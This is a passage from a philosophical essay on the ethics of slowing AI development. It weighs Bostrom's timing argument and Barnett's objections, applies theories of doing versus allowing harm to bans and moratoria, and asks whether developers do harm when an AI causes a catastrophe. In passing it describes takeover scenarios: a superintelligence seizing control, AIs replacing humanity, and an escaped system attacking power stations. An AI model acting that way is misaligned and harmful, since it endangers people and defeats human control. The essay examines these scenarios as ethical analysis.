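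But some people alive today might live much longer if medicine learned to stop ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1%, and the benefits to those people could be enormous. For someone who counts only existing people, he writes, "it is crucial that extant people be saved", and this "should lead her to emphasize speed of technological development". She must still weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

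Bostrom's 2026 model, which often favours an early launch, develops a possibility he described in 2003. He had also planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal view, but he says this work "might never get done".

### Replacement by AI

Barnett accepts that Bostrom's argument works for an asteroid, which could kill everyone and leave nobody to settle the galaxies. AI is different, he argues, because AI systems that destroyed humanity would still exist and could build their own civilisation and spread through space. He considers the deaths of eight billion people an absolute disaster, but one limited to a single generation, since the later 10²³ lives could still happen. He compares this to the way each generation dies and is replaced by the next. In his view, people who would delay AI to prevent such a replacement often care more about the human species than about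 the individuals in it.

However, an existential catastrophe need not end civilisation. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligence that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, as we do with giant pandas. Barnett's objection would succeed if AI successors had lives as good as ours, but if they filled the galaxies with machinery that felt nothing, we would lose nearly as much as in the asteroid case.

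Bostrom has called a world without conscious beings "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that we have no reason to think only biological brains can be conscious. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly suggests that any sufficiently complex mind may be conscious, and that an AI's desire to make a paperclip is not obviously less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch. But conscious AIs could have minds so strange that a civilisation of them would be worse than an empty universe. Dylan Richardson, one of Barnett's readers, imagines brief flashes of experience, or agony that stops only when a human gives positive feedback.

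AIs might also have the wrong values. Human parents share genes and a culture with their children, so the next generation usually cares about much of what the last one did. Barnett's critics doubt that AIs' values would be as close to ours. He answers that AIs learn from human writing, and that they could just as easily turn out better than us as worse.

Another reader, David Denkenberger, objected that the choice between the two futures would matter enormously unless their values were equal to within one part in a billion. He is probably right that they would differ. But we can only decide based on what we expect, and if we had no idea which future would be better, the expected difference could be close to zero. That kind of ignorance seems to me a reason to wait.

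An AI takeover would probably be permanent, but people who wait can still hand over power later if they learn that AI successors would do well.

Barnett also argued that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it, in which case the gain is some extra years of human control, which is very little by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but didn't think this was certain. Suppose a ten-year slowdown lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point, human control lasts in only 1% of the cases where the slowdown prevents a takeover, and a human future would be 10% better than an AI one. The slowdown still gains one part in 100,000 of the future's value, about 5,000 times what the delay loses on Ord's figure. Denkenberger thought the stakes would remain astronomical even if the chance of lasting control were one in a billion, but at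 those odds the slowdown in this example would lose more than it gained. Barnett's argument can therefore succeed in this example if the eventual loss of human control is very nearly certain.

His objection also doesn't cover every way AI could cause extinction. Toby Tremlett, another reader, pointed out that someone might use AI to design a biological weapon before AI systems could survive on their own. If everyone died, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop running too.

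### Effects that wash out

Barnett's doubts about long-term prediction also apply here. He argues that people who justify a delay by its effects over billions of years must show that it would permanently put civilisation on a better path, and that its effects would not fade over time.

Extinction is an obvious exception, because nobody remains to reverse it. We can also sometimes predict the broad outcome of a change without knowing the details. One reader suggested that an observer five million years ago who was told that humans were coming might have guessed that they would dominate chimpanzees and that chimpanzee numbers would fall.

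*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that AI could make effects other than extinction permanent too. When a human dictator dies, his successors may change course, but an AI system can copy itself exactly, store backups and check that its goals have not changed. A government could use such systems to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Groups that settled different star systems might also keep them forever, since the distances would make an attack very difficult. According to the article, this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. But it concedes that if the effects of everything short of extinction did fade over time, the right priority would be the survival of any civilisation that humans had started, including one run by AIs. Barnett's two objections are therefore stronger when combined.

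Lock-in can also count against a slowdown. In the article's example, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make the future 5% worse through authoritarian control. The future's expected value is 99% of its full value without this government and 95% with it. Barnett fears that enforcing a pause for decades would require a global police state. If he is right, such a pause could lower existential risk and still be a mistake on the impersonal view.

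### The weight of living people

Barnett objects on moral grounds that these numbers make the lives of everyone alive today negligible. On Bostrom's lower estimate, all 8.2 billion people alive today are worth less than a thousandth of a second of a fully settled supercluster. Barnett finds this ghastly and would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

A defender can reply that each living person counts as much as each future one, and that future people outnumber us. That is true, but it won't comfort a patient whose treatment comes too late because of a slowdown. The calculation is so lopsided that it leaves almost no room for the separate question of what people owe to such patients.

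Many people would also deny that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of happy lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a utopia of a hundred billion people and observes that, intuitively, if we could have it for certain, no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction. If there is an upper limit to value, settling the galaxies may add little. But a limit also has odd consequences, since what we ought to do today could depend on how many happy people live on distant planets.

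The case for caution doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. In Barnett's example, a ten-year pause loses 680 million lives and lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. For the pause to break even, extinction would have to mean the loss of 68 billion lives. About eight billion of these belong to people alive now, so we would need to count some 60 billion future people, roughly as many as would be born in 450 years at today's rate. Living people would make up about an eighth of the total, a substantial share. Someone could reject Bostrom's enormous numbers and still favour the pause if she gave full weight to the next few centuries and didn't think AIs would be an adequate replacement.

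### Caution without the doctrine

Bostrom compares the expected value of each path, so his argument does not depend on whether AI companies would kill people while supporters of a slowdown would only let them die. Even if an accelerationist persuaded everyone that killing is no worse than letting die, he would not have shown that we should hurry. He would still have to show that future people count for little, that AIs could replace us without much loss, or that a delay would not make humanity safer.

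Barnett, for example, doesn't find the distinction between doing and allowing harm very compelling, but he doesn't rely on that view to defend developing AI quickly.

However, the doctrine would give people a claim not to be killed, even for the sake of humanity's future, and Bostrom's argument includes no such claim. If only the expected number of lives matters, it would be right to kill a million people to lower the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, because on his lower estimate that would save an expected 10¹⁸ lives.

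## Does slowing AI do harm or allow it?

In 2026, Matthew Barnett and another reader argued about this question in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Barnett had written that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. The other reader objected to the word "harm". Someone with cancer can sue the factory that exposed him to a dangerous chemical, but he can't sue a scientist who retired a year before she would have found a cure, or the agency that refused her a grant.

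Barnett replied that retiring is different from stopping other people. He argued that a gunman who forces a surgeon to let you die harms you, and that a government that forcibly keeps AI companies from speeding up medicine does the same. His critic agreed about the gunman but didn't think the use of force was what made the act a harm. A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, without forcing anyone. And someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but the people she might have cured can't sue him.

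Barnett asked why it should matter whom people can sue. He had a point, since citizens usually can't sue a parliament for passing a bad law, however much it hurts them. The critic then conceded that anyone who dies has suffered a harm, but maintained that the disease is responsible for the death, not the people who slowed down research. The critic added that calling regulation harmful implicitly gives its supporters more to prove, since harm is harder to justify, and suggested saying instead that regulation has a cost in lives. Bostrom also writes of the "cost of waiting". The critic admitted that talking about a cost still treats faster progress as the baseline, but it doesn't accuse anyone of hurting the sick.

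The complaint about wording is reasonable, but blaming the disease does little to settle whether slowing AI does harm or allows it. The gunman's victim also dies of a disease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most modern accounts of causation count a person who never waters her houseplants as a cause of their death, even though they die of drought. In this broad sense, a cancer and a ban on AI research could both be causes of the same death.

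Barnett's claim that he would have lived if nobody had intervened is also not enough to show that slowing AI does harm rather than allows it. Shelly Kagan imagines a prince who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and the prince starves. The king has only let him die, even though the prince would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat if the king had never existed.

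### Removing a barrier

The gunman takes away something that would have saved the patient, but doesn't touch him. Philosophers call this barrier removal and often use a safety net as the example.

A man jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter puts up a net that stands by itself and runs off to help elsewhere. An enemy of the man takes the net away, and the man hits the ground and dies. Most people would say the enemy killed him.

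In another case, a doctor has connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. She disconnects the first patient to save the five. Here she seems to let the first patient die.

In the third case, a man has given his accountant full control of his finances. Because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to give away a tenth of the man's income to save the lives of people in a poor village. The man phones and tells him not to. He may be selfish, but he doesn't seem to have killed the villagers. Jonathan Bennett devised the original version of this example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

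In all three cases someone acts, and the victims die of a danger that this person did not create, so neither fact distinguishes the killing from the other two cases. A government that bans AI research also acts, and the diseases existed before the ban. Whether the government is more like the enemy, the doctor or the man on the phone depends on how those cases differ.

### Four ways to classify it

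Warren Quinn and Bennett treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm results from something the agent did. This gives the right answer about the enemy, but they have to explain why the doctor and the man on the phone don't seem to have killed anyone.

Samuel Rickless instead classifies all of these cases as allowing harm. Philosophers usually attribute this view to Philippa Foot too, since she counted enabling as a kind of allowing. Fiona Woollard, however, doubts that Foot meant this category to cover every safety net. Rickless thinks the enemy seems like a killer because of his malice. If a passer-by moved the same net to catch five other people, Rickless says, she would merely allow the first man to die.

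Rickless's view faces some awkward examples. Someone who pulls the lever on a gallows only removes the trapdoor that was holding the prisoner up. Jonathan Schaffer points out that many guns work similarly, because the trigger releases a part that was keeping the gun from firing. Nobody wants to say that shooting a person is merely allowing him to die. Rickless answers that the man on the gallows was in no danger until the trapdoor opened, so whoever pulled the lever started the harmful sequence. The same answer should work for guns. A ban on AI medicine still wouldn't count as doing harm, because the patients are already ill or will become ill anyway.

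Jeff McMahan thinks that some removals do harm and others allow it. He asks three questions:

- Did the person who takes the protection away also provide it?
- Is the protection self-sustaining, or does it need more from that person?
- Is it already working?

Someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier and it either needs more from him or is not yet working. Otherwise he does harm. The man on the phone stops his own money before it reaches anyone, so he allows the deaths. The doctor's respirator is already keeping the patient alive, but it needs her continued help, so she also allows the death. The enemy didn't provide the net and so does harm. McMahan adds that people can act as a team or on each other's behalf, so a second firefighter may move the first one's net to catch five people without becoming a killer.

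Hanging is a problem case for his rule. If the man who pulls the lever also owns the trapdoor, he is withdrawing a support that depends on the continued use of his property, so the rule may imply that he only allows the prisoner to die.

Woollard also has a mixed view, but she puts more weight on ownership. On her account, a missing barrier is normally a background condition, but it can become part of the harmful sequence if, for example, the barrier belonged to the victim. So breaking a flood wall that a man owns is more like pushing water into his house than like refusing to build him a wall.

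Other philosophers think barrier removal belongs in a third category, though they disagree about its moral weight:

- Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is usually no worse than allowing harm, but becomes worse when the agent doesn't own what the victim needs.
- Timothy Hall calls it denying people resources. To judge it, he asks who has a right to the resource. He doesn't think the answer comes from the basic personal rights that people would have even without a state.
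- Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm and place it between the other two. A man might have to lose an arm rather than push someone off a cliff, but only a finger rather than take away the net.

Barry, Øverland and Matthew Lindauer also have experimental evidence that ordinary people describe and judge enabling harm as distinct from both doing and allowing it. This doesn't prove that the distinction matters morally, since people could all be mistaken. But the doctrine of doing and allowing draws much of its support from common moral opinion, so its defenders can't easily dismiss the result.

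### Five kinds of slowdown

McMahan devised his questions for cases where protection already exists or is about to arrive. The table applies them to AI by treating medical progress as help on its way to patients, an assumption that favours Barnett's position.

| Slowdown | Who provides the help? | Does it need more from those slowing AI? | Is it already working? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company shelves its own model | The company | Yes | No | Allowing |
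| A state forbids a company's work | The company | No | No | Doing |
| States sign a moratorium | States for public projects, companies for private ones | Yes for public projects, no for private ones | No | Allowing for public projects, doing for private ones |
| A campaigner lobbies for a moratorium | Companies and laboratories | No | No | Doing, if lobbying counts as withdrawing help |
| A regulator withdraws a medical AI that patients rely on | Its maker and the hospitals | No | Yes | Doing |

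#### A company shelves its own model

On almost every theory, the company allows harm rather than doing it. It stops offering help that only it could have provided, like the man who phones his accountant. Quinn and Bennett can agree as long as the company simply stops working. In Bennett's terms, nearly everything its staff could have done with their time would have left the patients uncured, because building a frontier model takes years of specific work.

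Quinn and McMahan disagree about a company that finishes the model and then deletes it. Quinn would say the company does harm, because deleting a model is an action. McMahan would still say it allows harm, because the company made the model and nobody was using it yet. McMahan's answer seems better, because it would be odd to say that the company lets patients die if it leaves the model on a disk but kills them if it erases the disk.

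#### A state forbids a company's work

This is the case Barnett had in mind, and the theories differ most on it. Quinn and Bennett should say that the state does harm, because it passes and enforces a law. McMahan should agree, because the state is taking away someone else's help. For Rickless, the state only allows harm. It lacks even the malice that makes the enemy with the net look like a killer, since it has none towards the sick.

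Woollard's answer depends on whom the cure belongs to. If patients have no claim to it, its absence is probably a background condition for their deaths, and the state allows the deaths. So although McMahan and Woollard both have mixed views, they could disagree about the ban, because his view depends on who provided the help rather than who owned it.

Because the state doesn't own the company's models, Hanser would say that the ban prevents people from being saved, and that this is worse than allowing harm. That description seems the most natural, since a state that closes a private laboratory does more than stand aside but doesn't make anyone ill. The answer could change if the state had been providing part of the help, for example by lending the company a national laboratory's computers. Taking those back would be more like disconnecting the doctor's respirator.

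McMahan's remark about teams could also apply here. In Amodei's plan, frontier companies would agree on common limits and governments would support them. If a company asked for a law to hold it to its own promise, the state could be acting on its behalf, like the second firefighter, but this wouldn't be true of a company that didn't want to slow down.

#### States sign a moratorium

A moratorium combines different kinds of conduct. A government withholds help it would have provided when it cancels its own AI programme, but it blocks someone else's help when it forbids private companies to continue. Sarah McGrath argues that the same behaviour can involve both doing and allowing harm. Behaviour that involves both doesn't count as merely allowing harm, so governments couldn't excuse the whole moratorium by pointing to the part that covers their own laboratories.

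A government that blocks AI work with partners still blocks it, even if the others would have done so without its signature. Similarly, the assassin Sassan killed his victim even though a second assassin stood ready to do it. Having partners can, however, make a government's share of the responsibility harder to work out.

#### A campaigner lobbies for a moratorium

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If governments adopted the treaty because of their book, would Yudkowsky and Soares have done harm to the sick?

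Bennett's account suggests that people who campaign successfully for a ban do harm, since most other things they could have done would not have led to one. But on that view, almost any successful political argument does harm if somebody loses by it. A campaigner gives legislators reasons, which they can reject, and takes nothing away from patients herself. We should probably judge her as we judge an adviser, by whether she was honest and careful with the facts. The same applies to someone who persuades a government not to regulate AI.

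#### A regulator withdraws a medical AI

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to warn staff about sepsis, and a regulator orders the hospital to switch it off as part of a general slowdown. The regulator didn't provide the system, doesn't have to do anything to keep it running, and knows that it is protecting patients now. On McMahan's account, all three facts count against the regulator. For Quinn and Bennett, the order is a case of doing harm, and Hanser would consider it worse than ordinary allowing. Only Rickless would group it with failing to help, and his view is least plausible here.

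If the hospital switched off the same system because it could no longer pay staff to run it, McMahan would say that the hospital allowed the resulting deaths. The patients would lose the same protection, but the hospital would be withdrawing its own help.

A recall is different if the system itself is dangerous. A regulator who withdraws a sepsis alarm because it misses most cases may be protecting the patients who rely on it.

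### Claims to a cure nobody has invented

A ban on frontier research comes long before any such alarm or drug exists. Barnett's critic thinks people have no moral or legal right to the results of a scientist's work, except perhaps when the public has already paid for it. This seems right about the work itself, since a chemist who would rather paint has no duty to develop a cancer drug.

But even if patients have no right to the cure, Barnett can say they have a weaker claim that others not stop people who are willing to help them. Suppose a woman is carrying soup to a hungry neighbour and a stranger blocks her path. The neighbour has no right to the soup, which she could have eaten herself, but he still seems to have a complaint against the stranger.

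Frances Kamm's account of letting die gives some support to this. If a patient dies because a company abandons its own research, he loses only life he would have had through that company's help. But if he dies because a state closed the company, he loses life he would have had without the state's help. However, the stronger claim Kamm describes covers what people already have, and the patient doesn't have the cure yet.

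Barnett's example looks different if the surgeon is stopped much earlier. If soldiers stop her at the door of the operating theatre, they wrong the man on the table. If they instead stop her on her first day of medical school, they wrong her, and people she would have saved may die thirty years later, but it's much harder to believe that the soldiers kill those people. Similarly, a government that closes the medical school to save money may be making a terrible decision, but nobody would say it had killed all the patients the school's graduates would have saved.

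At the theatre door, the surgeon has taken on a particular patient, who has stopped looking for other help and would probably live if she went ahead with the operation. None of this is true at the medical school. Frontier AI research is closer to the school than to the theatre, because the model, the drug and the trials don't exist yet. A drug company that has finished those trials and is ready to supply a dying patient is more like the surgeon at the theatre door.

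American law draws a somewhat similar line. It allows people to sue someone who deliberately kept a rescuer from reaching them. But in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs that regulators have not approved, even though those drugs already exist. Courts also have to consider questions such as who should run drug policy, so their rulings are only weak evidence about morality. But they show that people can condemn someone who blocks a rescuer without treating every regulator the same way.

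The patient can complain about a blocked rescue even if it wasn't certain to work. In the LessWrong discussion of *In defence of the human agency*, one contributor argues that carrying on as we are could count as directly causing harm only if superintelligent AI were guaranteed to find the cure for cancer. This makes the patient's complaint too easy to dismiss, because we don't require guarantees in other cases. If a man poisons a woman's meals and she dies, he has killed her, even if she had a 20% chance of surviving. The patient's complaint is much weaker, though, if the chance of a cure was one in a thousand than if it was nine in ten.

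Patients plausibly have a claim against those who block willing helpers, and that claim is stronger the closer the help is to reaching them. On this view, Woollard's account is close to Hanser's. Both imply that a ban on frontier research wrongs the sick much less than seizing a finished drug would.

### Stopping a rescuer who endangers others

Barnett's gunman has no good reason to stop the surgeon. Suppose instead that the surgeon is about to cut up a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients, and a policewoman draws her gun and stops him. The five die. Like the gunman, she has used force against a doctor who was trying to save lives, but it would be absurd to say that she killed his patients, who had no claim to be saved in that way.

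Foot's jeep story can illustrate the same point. Suppose a woman sees that the rescuers are about to drive over the man trapped on the road, and rolls a log in front of the jeep. The man survives and the five drown.

This is awkward for the theory that removing a barrier always does harm. The woman acts, and five people die as a result. If she has done harm to five people in order to protect one, her act should count as wrong under the doctrine of doing and allowing, and probably as a worse wrong than the driver's. Yet hardly anyone would condemn her. Quinn could answer that the five have no right to a rescue that kills somebody else, so she hasn't violated any right of theirs. That seems correct, but it means that Barnett could win the argument about the word "harm" without showing that a ban wrongs anyone.

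Whether the comparison helps supporters of a slowdown depends on how dangerous AI is. Ambulances drive fast through towns and sometimes hit people. We accept this because the risk on each journey is tiny, the drivers follow rules, and anyone in town may need an ambulance one day. A man who blocked an ambulance because of that risk would be a danger to others. If AI is as safe as Barnett believes, a state that bans it is in a similar position.

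People who fear a catastrophe think they are the man on the road in front of the jeep. Olle Häggström is 58 and thinks the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. At his age he might also benefit from better medicine, so he is both the man on the road and one of the people awaiting rescue. If he were the only person at risk, he could decide for himself whether to take the chance. But a patient who would accept the danger for himself can't accept it on Häggström's behalf.

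Now suppose there is fog, and the woman with the log isn't sure whether she has seen a man or a sack. If she is almost certain that it's a sack, she should let the jeep through. As it becomes more likely to be a man, she has more reason to stop it. Someone who only counted deaths would let the jeep through even if she were certain it was a man, because five is more than one. Someone who accepts the doctrine would stop it at some level of confidence below certainty, although the doctrine doesn't set an exact threshold.

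If she stops the jeep and the man on the road turns out to be a sack, five people have drowned and no one has been saved. We would excuse her if she had looked carefully and had no time to check. We would be much less forgiving if she had refused to look, or if she could have let the rescuers drive up slowly and lift the man off the road. A state that wants to stop AI research likewise has a duty to find out how dangerous the research is and to choose a measure that preserves as much of its benefit as possible. If a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would make the work safe enough, a total ban would be like leaving the log across the road when the rescuers could have moved the man and driven on.

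### The burden of justification

Some ways of slowing AI plainly allow harm rather than do it, such as when a company holds back its own model, a researcher resigns, or a government cancels its own AI programme or declines to fund someone else's. Each still needs a good reason, but not one strong enough to justify killing. A serious risk to other people would normally be enough, even if about as many deaths were expected from slowing AI as from not slowing it.

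A regulator who withdraws a medical AI that is working well has to meet a much higher standard. A general wish to slow the technology would not be enough, because patients would lose protection they already have and might not have time to replace it. The regulator should have strong evidence that the system endangers its patients or others, and should arrange a substitute before switching it off if at all possible.

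Whether bans and moratoria on private research do harm or allow it is contested. They are most convincingly described as the state blocking a distant rescue, which is worse than declining to help but not as bad as killing. Supporters of a ban therefore can't say, as Barnett's critic does, that only the disease is responsible for patients' deaths. They have to show that the research endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk, and that a milder measure wouldn't protect those people well enough. They don't have to show that the ban will save many times more lives than are lost because of it, as they might if it were the same as poisoning the patients.

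Much of Barnett's case still holds, because the benefits he expects from faster AI are just as large if a slowdown only allows people to go without them. But he can no longer argue directly from the gunman example to every kind of regulation.

The burden also continues after a ban begins. In one of Quinn's examples, a man is on a train that is about to run over someone tied to the track. He could stop the train but doesn't, because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the man kills the person even though he does nothing, because he wants the train to keep going. A ban also stays in force without further action, and Bostrom worries that stigma and bureaucracy could make a temporary halt permanent. If legislators kept the ban after the danger had passed because it suited them, they could not excuse themselves by saying that they had merely done nothing. To avoid this, they could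 give the ban an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to make their case again.

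## Does building an AI that causes a catastrophe count as doing harm?

The doctrine of doing and allowing counts heavily against an AI company only if the company does harm when its system kills people. There are reasons to doubt that it does. No company wants a catastrophe or can be sure that one will happen. The system might also kill people by methods nobody at the company thought of, long after its engineers moved on to other work.

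### Harm without intention or certainty

A company can do harm without meaning to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a driver who runs into a pedestrian without realising it has still killed her.

A developer can also do harm that was never certain. A poisoner whose victim dies has killed them, even if the victim had a 20% chance of surviving. People may miss this because "making" something happen can mean guaranteeing it, while "allowing" it can mean only making it possible. But a woman who ignores a plant that only she can water guarantees its death, and she still only allows it to die. If an AI system had a 5% chance of killing everyone and then did so, its developer would have killed them.

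If the system turned out to be safe, the developer would have risked people's lives without killing anyone. The developer has to decide before it knows whether the system is safe, so people who accept the doctrine need a rule for risks. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses one proposed by the philosopher Seth Lazar. The rule ranks possible outcomes by how strongly moral reasons count for or against them, so that killing someone ranks below letting someone die, and then weights each outcome by its probability.

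They reject the simpler rule of ignoring every risk below some fixed probability. Suppose a woman is about to press a button that will bring her a modest benefit, and its chance of killing one person is just below that threshold. She then learns that it has the same chance of killing a million people. She has to reconsider, and so does a company that dismisses a small risk of catastrophe because people risk equally unlikely harms when they drive.

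### Harm through other people

An AI could also cause a catastrophe because somebody misused it. Warren Quinn suggested that the doctrine might not cover harm that is remote from what we do and more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen disagree. In their example, a brutal dictatorship wants to buy weapons from a trader who knows it will use them to murder civilians. They think he should refuse, even though a competitor will then make the sale, because selling the weapons would make him an active party to the murders. It may sound odd to say that he killed the civilians himself, but someone can be an active party to murder without personally doing the killing, as Charles Manson was.

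The example is a problem for AI companies that defend their work by saying a rival would otherwise do it, because the rival's willingness doesn't turn a company's own contribution into something it merely allows. But the arms trader knows what his customer intends. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people, a few of whom are murderers, is more like a shop that sells kitchen knives. The company becomes more like the arms trader if it releases the model without safeguards after its own tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

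### When a machine does the harm

Sometimes no human misuses the system. If the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident had shut down a hospital and patients had died, would the company that set them running have done harm?

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard considers this kind of question for driverless cars. The rule against doing harm normally protects us from people, not from natural events such as lightning, which don't violate anyone's rights. Some philosophers think autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than human agents, because the machines lack the consciousness that real beliefs and desires require. But Christian List argues that a driverless car could have beliefs, make moral judgements and be responsible for what it does, much as a corporation can.

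The developer bears some responsibility whether the system is an agent or an object. If it is an agent, the developer resembles the arms trader. If it is an object, the developer may still have done harm, because people can do harm with objects they don't understand. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician with a huge box containing millions of mechanisms. He has no idea how they work, but he tells a volunteer that if she presses a button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will die. If she presses it and the person dies, she has killed that person. So a developer can't excuse itself by saying that nobody understands how its model reached a decision. Unlike the volunteer, however, the developer doesn't know beforehand that anyone will die.

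It is harder to say who does harm when a machine is already running. Woollard describes a driver who is too scared to swerve as his car skids towards a pedestrian. He does harm even though he only freezes, because we treat the car as an extension of his body. But a man who deliberately lets a rolling log hit his enemy merely allows the injury, even if he could easily have stopped it. With driverless cars, we haven't yet settled whether the maker, the owner or the passenger counts as doing what the car does. Woollard thinks we may need conventions to decide. She doesn't regard these as make-believe, since our rule for ordinary drivers may also rest partly on convention.

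One suggestion, which Woollard takes from Sven Nyholm, is to look at who supervises the machine. If people can adjust its settings and switch it off, we can hold them responsible roughly as we hold a superior responsible for subordinates. This would work for most AI products today, but it works badly for an AI that has escaped, because nobody can switch it off. It would be perverse if a company became less responsible by building something it couldn't control. We should instead look at when the company still had control and chose to release the system. Similarly, a man who opens a tiger's cage does harm if the tiger mauls a passer-by, even though he can't control the tiger once it is out.

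Frances Kamm has also asked whether the doctrine applies to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks this depends on why we accept the doctrine. It applies to machines as it does to humans if the reason is the victim's moral status, but it might not if the reason is the agent's personal point of view, because a machine without experiences has no such point of view.

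Woollard relies on both kinds of reason. A pedestrian's body belongs to him whether a person or a machine runs him over, so a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital must stop if someone is trapped on the road ahead. But the car doesn't own its body as a person does, so the usual reason for letting people refuse to help doesn't apply to it. The law could require an empty car to put itself in the way of a crash, even if that would be too much to ask of a human driver. The car's owner has some claim to it, but Woollard considers this much weaker than a person's claim to her own body. The same is presumably true of a company's claim to its models, so a company has less freedom to withhold a safe and useful model than a person has to refuse to donate a kidney.

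### Letting oneself do harm

A company may release a system and only later discover that it is dangerous. If the company could withdraw the system but leaves it running, it fails to prevent harm caused by its own earlier act. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm, and Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have shown how difficult it is to classify as doing or allowing harm.

In one of their cases, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning. A man drinks from the pot every afternoon and will die unless she warns him. Her silence would not be a killing in itself, but it would let what she did this morning become one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two harder choices that Hanna gives her:

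- She has time either to warn the man or to save five strangers from drowning. People should normally save the larger number, but it seems that she must warn the man.
- Five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over someone who is lying unconscious on a mountain path. If keeping silent were as bad as killing, she should kill the one to avoid killing the five. But it seems wrong to drive over him.

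Letting oneself do harm therefore seems harder to justify than merely allowing harm, but easier to justify than actually doing harm. Persson doubts that anyone can defend this position. He finds it mysterious that what the woman does now should matter more than what she did this morning. He also sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's.

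Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, suggests that the woman has wronged the man by putting him in danger, and that we have special obligations to people we have wronged. This explains why he comes before the strangers, without implying that she may run someone over to reach him. But Unruh also thinks she must warn him even if she put the poison in the teapot only to hide it from a murderer. It is less clear then that she has wronged anybody. A company that released a system after careful testing could say the same, although its duty to withdraw the system seems just as strong.

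A company can let itself do harm even if all its staff have changed since it created the danger. In one of Unruh's examples, a city council bought cheap, faulty railway switches years ago. If the council doesn't replace them, it lets itself do harm. If a pressure group could have persuaded the council to act but didn't, it merely allows the harm. An AI company with a new chief executive is like the council. An outside evaluator who noticed the danger and kept quiet would be more like the pressure group, though evaluators have usually promised to speak up.

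The company may also be unsure whether there is any danger. Unruh imagines that the woman can't remember whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. Five strangers have definitely swallowed arsenic, and she can either save them or go back and pour the tea away. Unruh thinks the woman is allowed to go back even if she is only 75% certain she used arsenic, but admits that such concern for one's own actions is hard to justify. If Unruh is right, a company need not wait for proof of danger before withdrawing a suspect system, even if some patients benefit from it.

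The case of the unconscious man on the mountain path shows that there are limits to what a company may do to repair its mistake. If its system had escaped and was attacking power stations, the company would have a strong duty to stop it. But that duty wouldn't entitle the company to release a more powerful, barely tested system to stop the first if the second might kill people who had been safe until then.

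A company that publishes a model's weights can't undo the release, because anyone can keep a copy. Unruh discusses someone who can disable in advance the button that would let her reverse a later decision. Unruh argues that if we ought to reverse our wrong decisions when we can, it seems equally plausible that we shouldn't make ourselves unable to reverse them. A company that has published a dangerous model's weights can truthfully say that it isn't refusing to withdraw the model, but only because it gave up the ability to withdraw it.

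### States and regulators

A state that lets a company release a dangerous system usually allows the harm rather than doing it. The company builds and releases the system, and the state fails to stop it. This is true even if the law requires a licence and an official signs it. The result is the same under Jeff McMahan's test for removing a barrier, because the state created the licensing system and has to keep enforcing it. But if a national government struck down a province's safety law to speed up a release, McMahan would count that as doing harm, because someone else had provided the barrier.

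A state can fund a dangerous activity as well as permit it. Unruh finds it plausible that a government does harm if it provides extensive funding for coal-fired power stations, because the funding contributes to climate change. A government that paid for a dangerous AI system would be in a similar position. If it could later have shut the system down but didn't, it would be letting itself do harm, even if the ministers who approved the money had since left office.

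The doctrine applies differently to a developer than to a regulator that only permits or forbids private work. A developer that goes ahead risks doing harm, while stopping only allows patients to die, so the doctrine clearly favours stopping. A regulator that permits the work only allows whatever harm the AI does. Forbidding the work blocks a distant rescue, which is plausibly somewhat worse than merely allowing harm. Neither of the regulator's choices is a straightforward case of doing harm, and the doctrine on its own may even count slightly against a ban.

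A policeman who ignores a poisoner only allows a death, but he still ought to step in, because people have a claim not to be poisoned and it is his job to protect them. A regulator can reason in the same way. If a company would wrong people by exposing them to its system, the regulator has a strong reason to stop it, whether or not letting the company proceed would count as doing harm. If the company would wrong nobody, perhaps because the risk is tiny, the regulator has to compare the lives at stake in allowing the work with those at stake in blocking it, and needs a good reason to block it.

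### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen base an argument against the doctrine on the worry that, if causing harm is so hard to justify, people may not be permitted to do anything. When a woman drives to the supermarket, she slightly delays other drivers. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who will drive cars, have accidents and perhaps have children. Over the centuries, the woman's trip may cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

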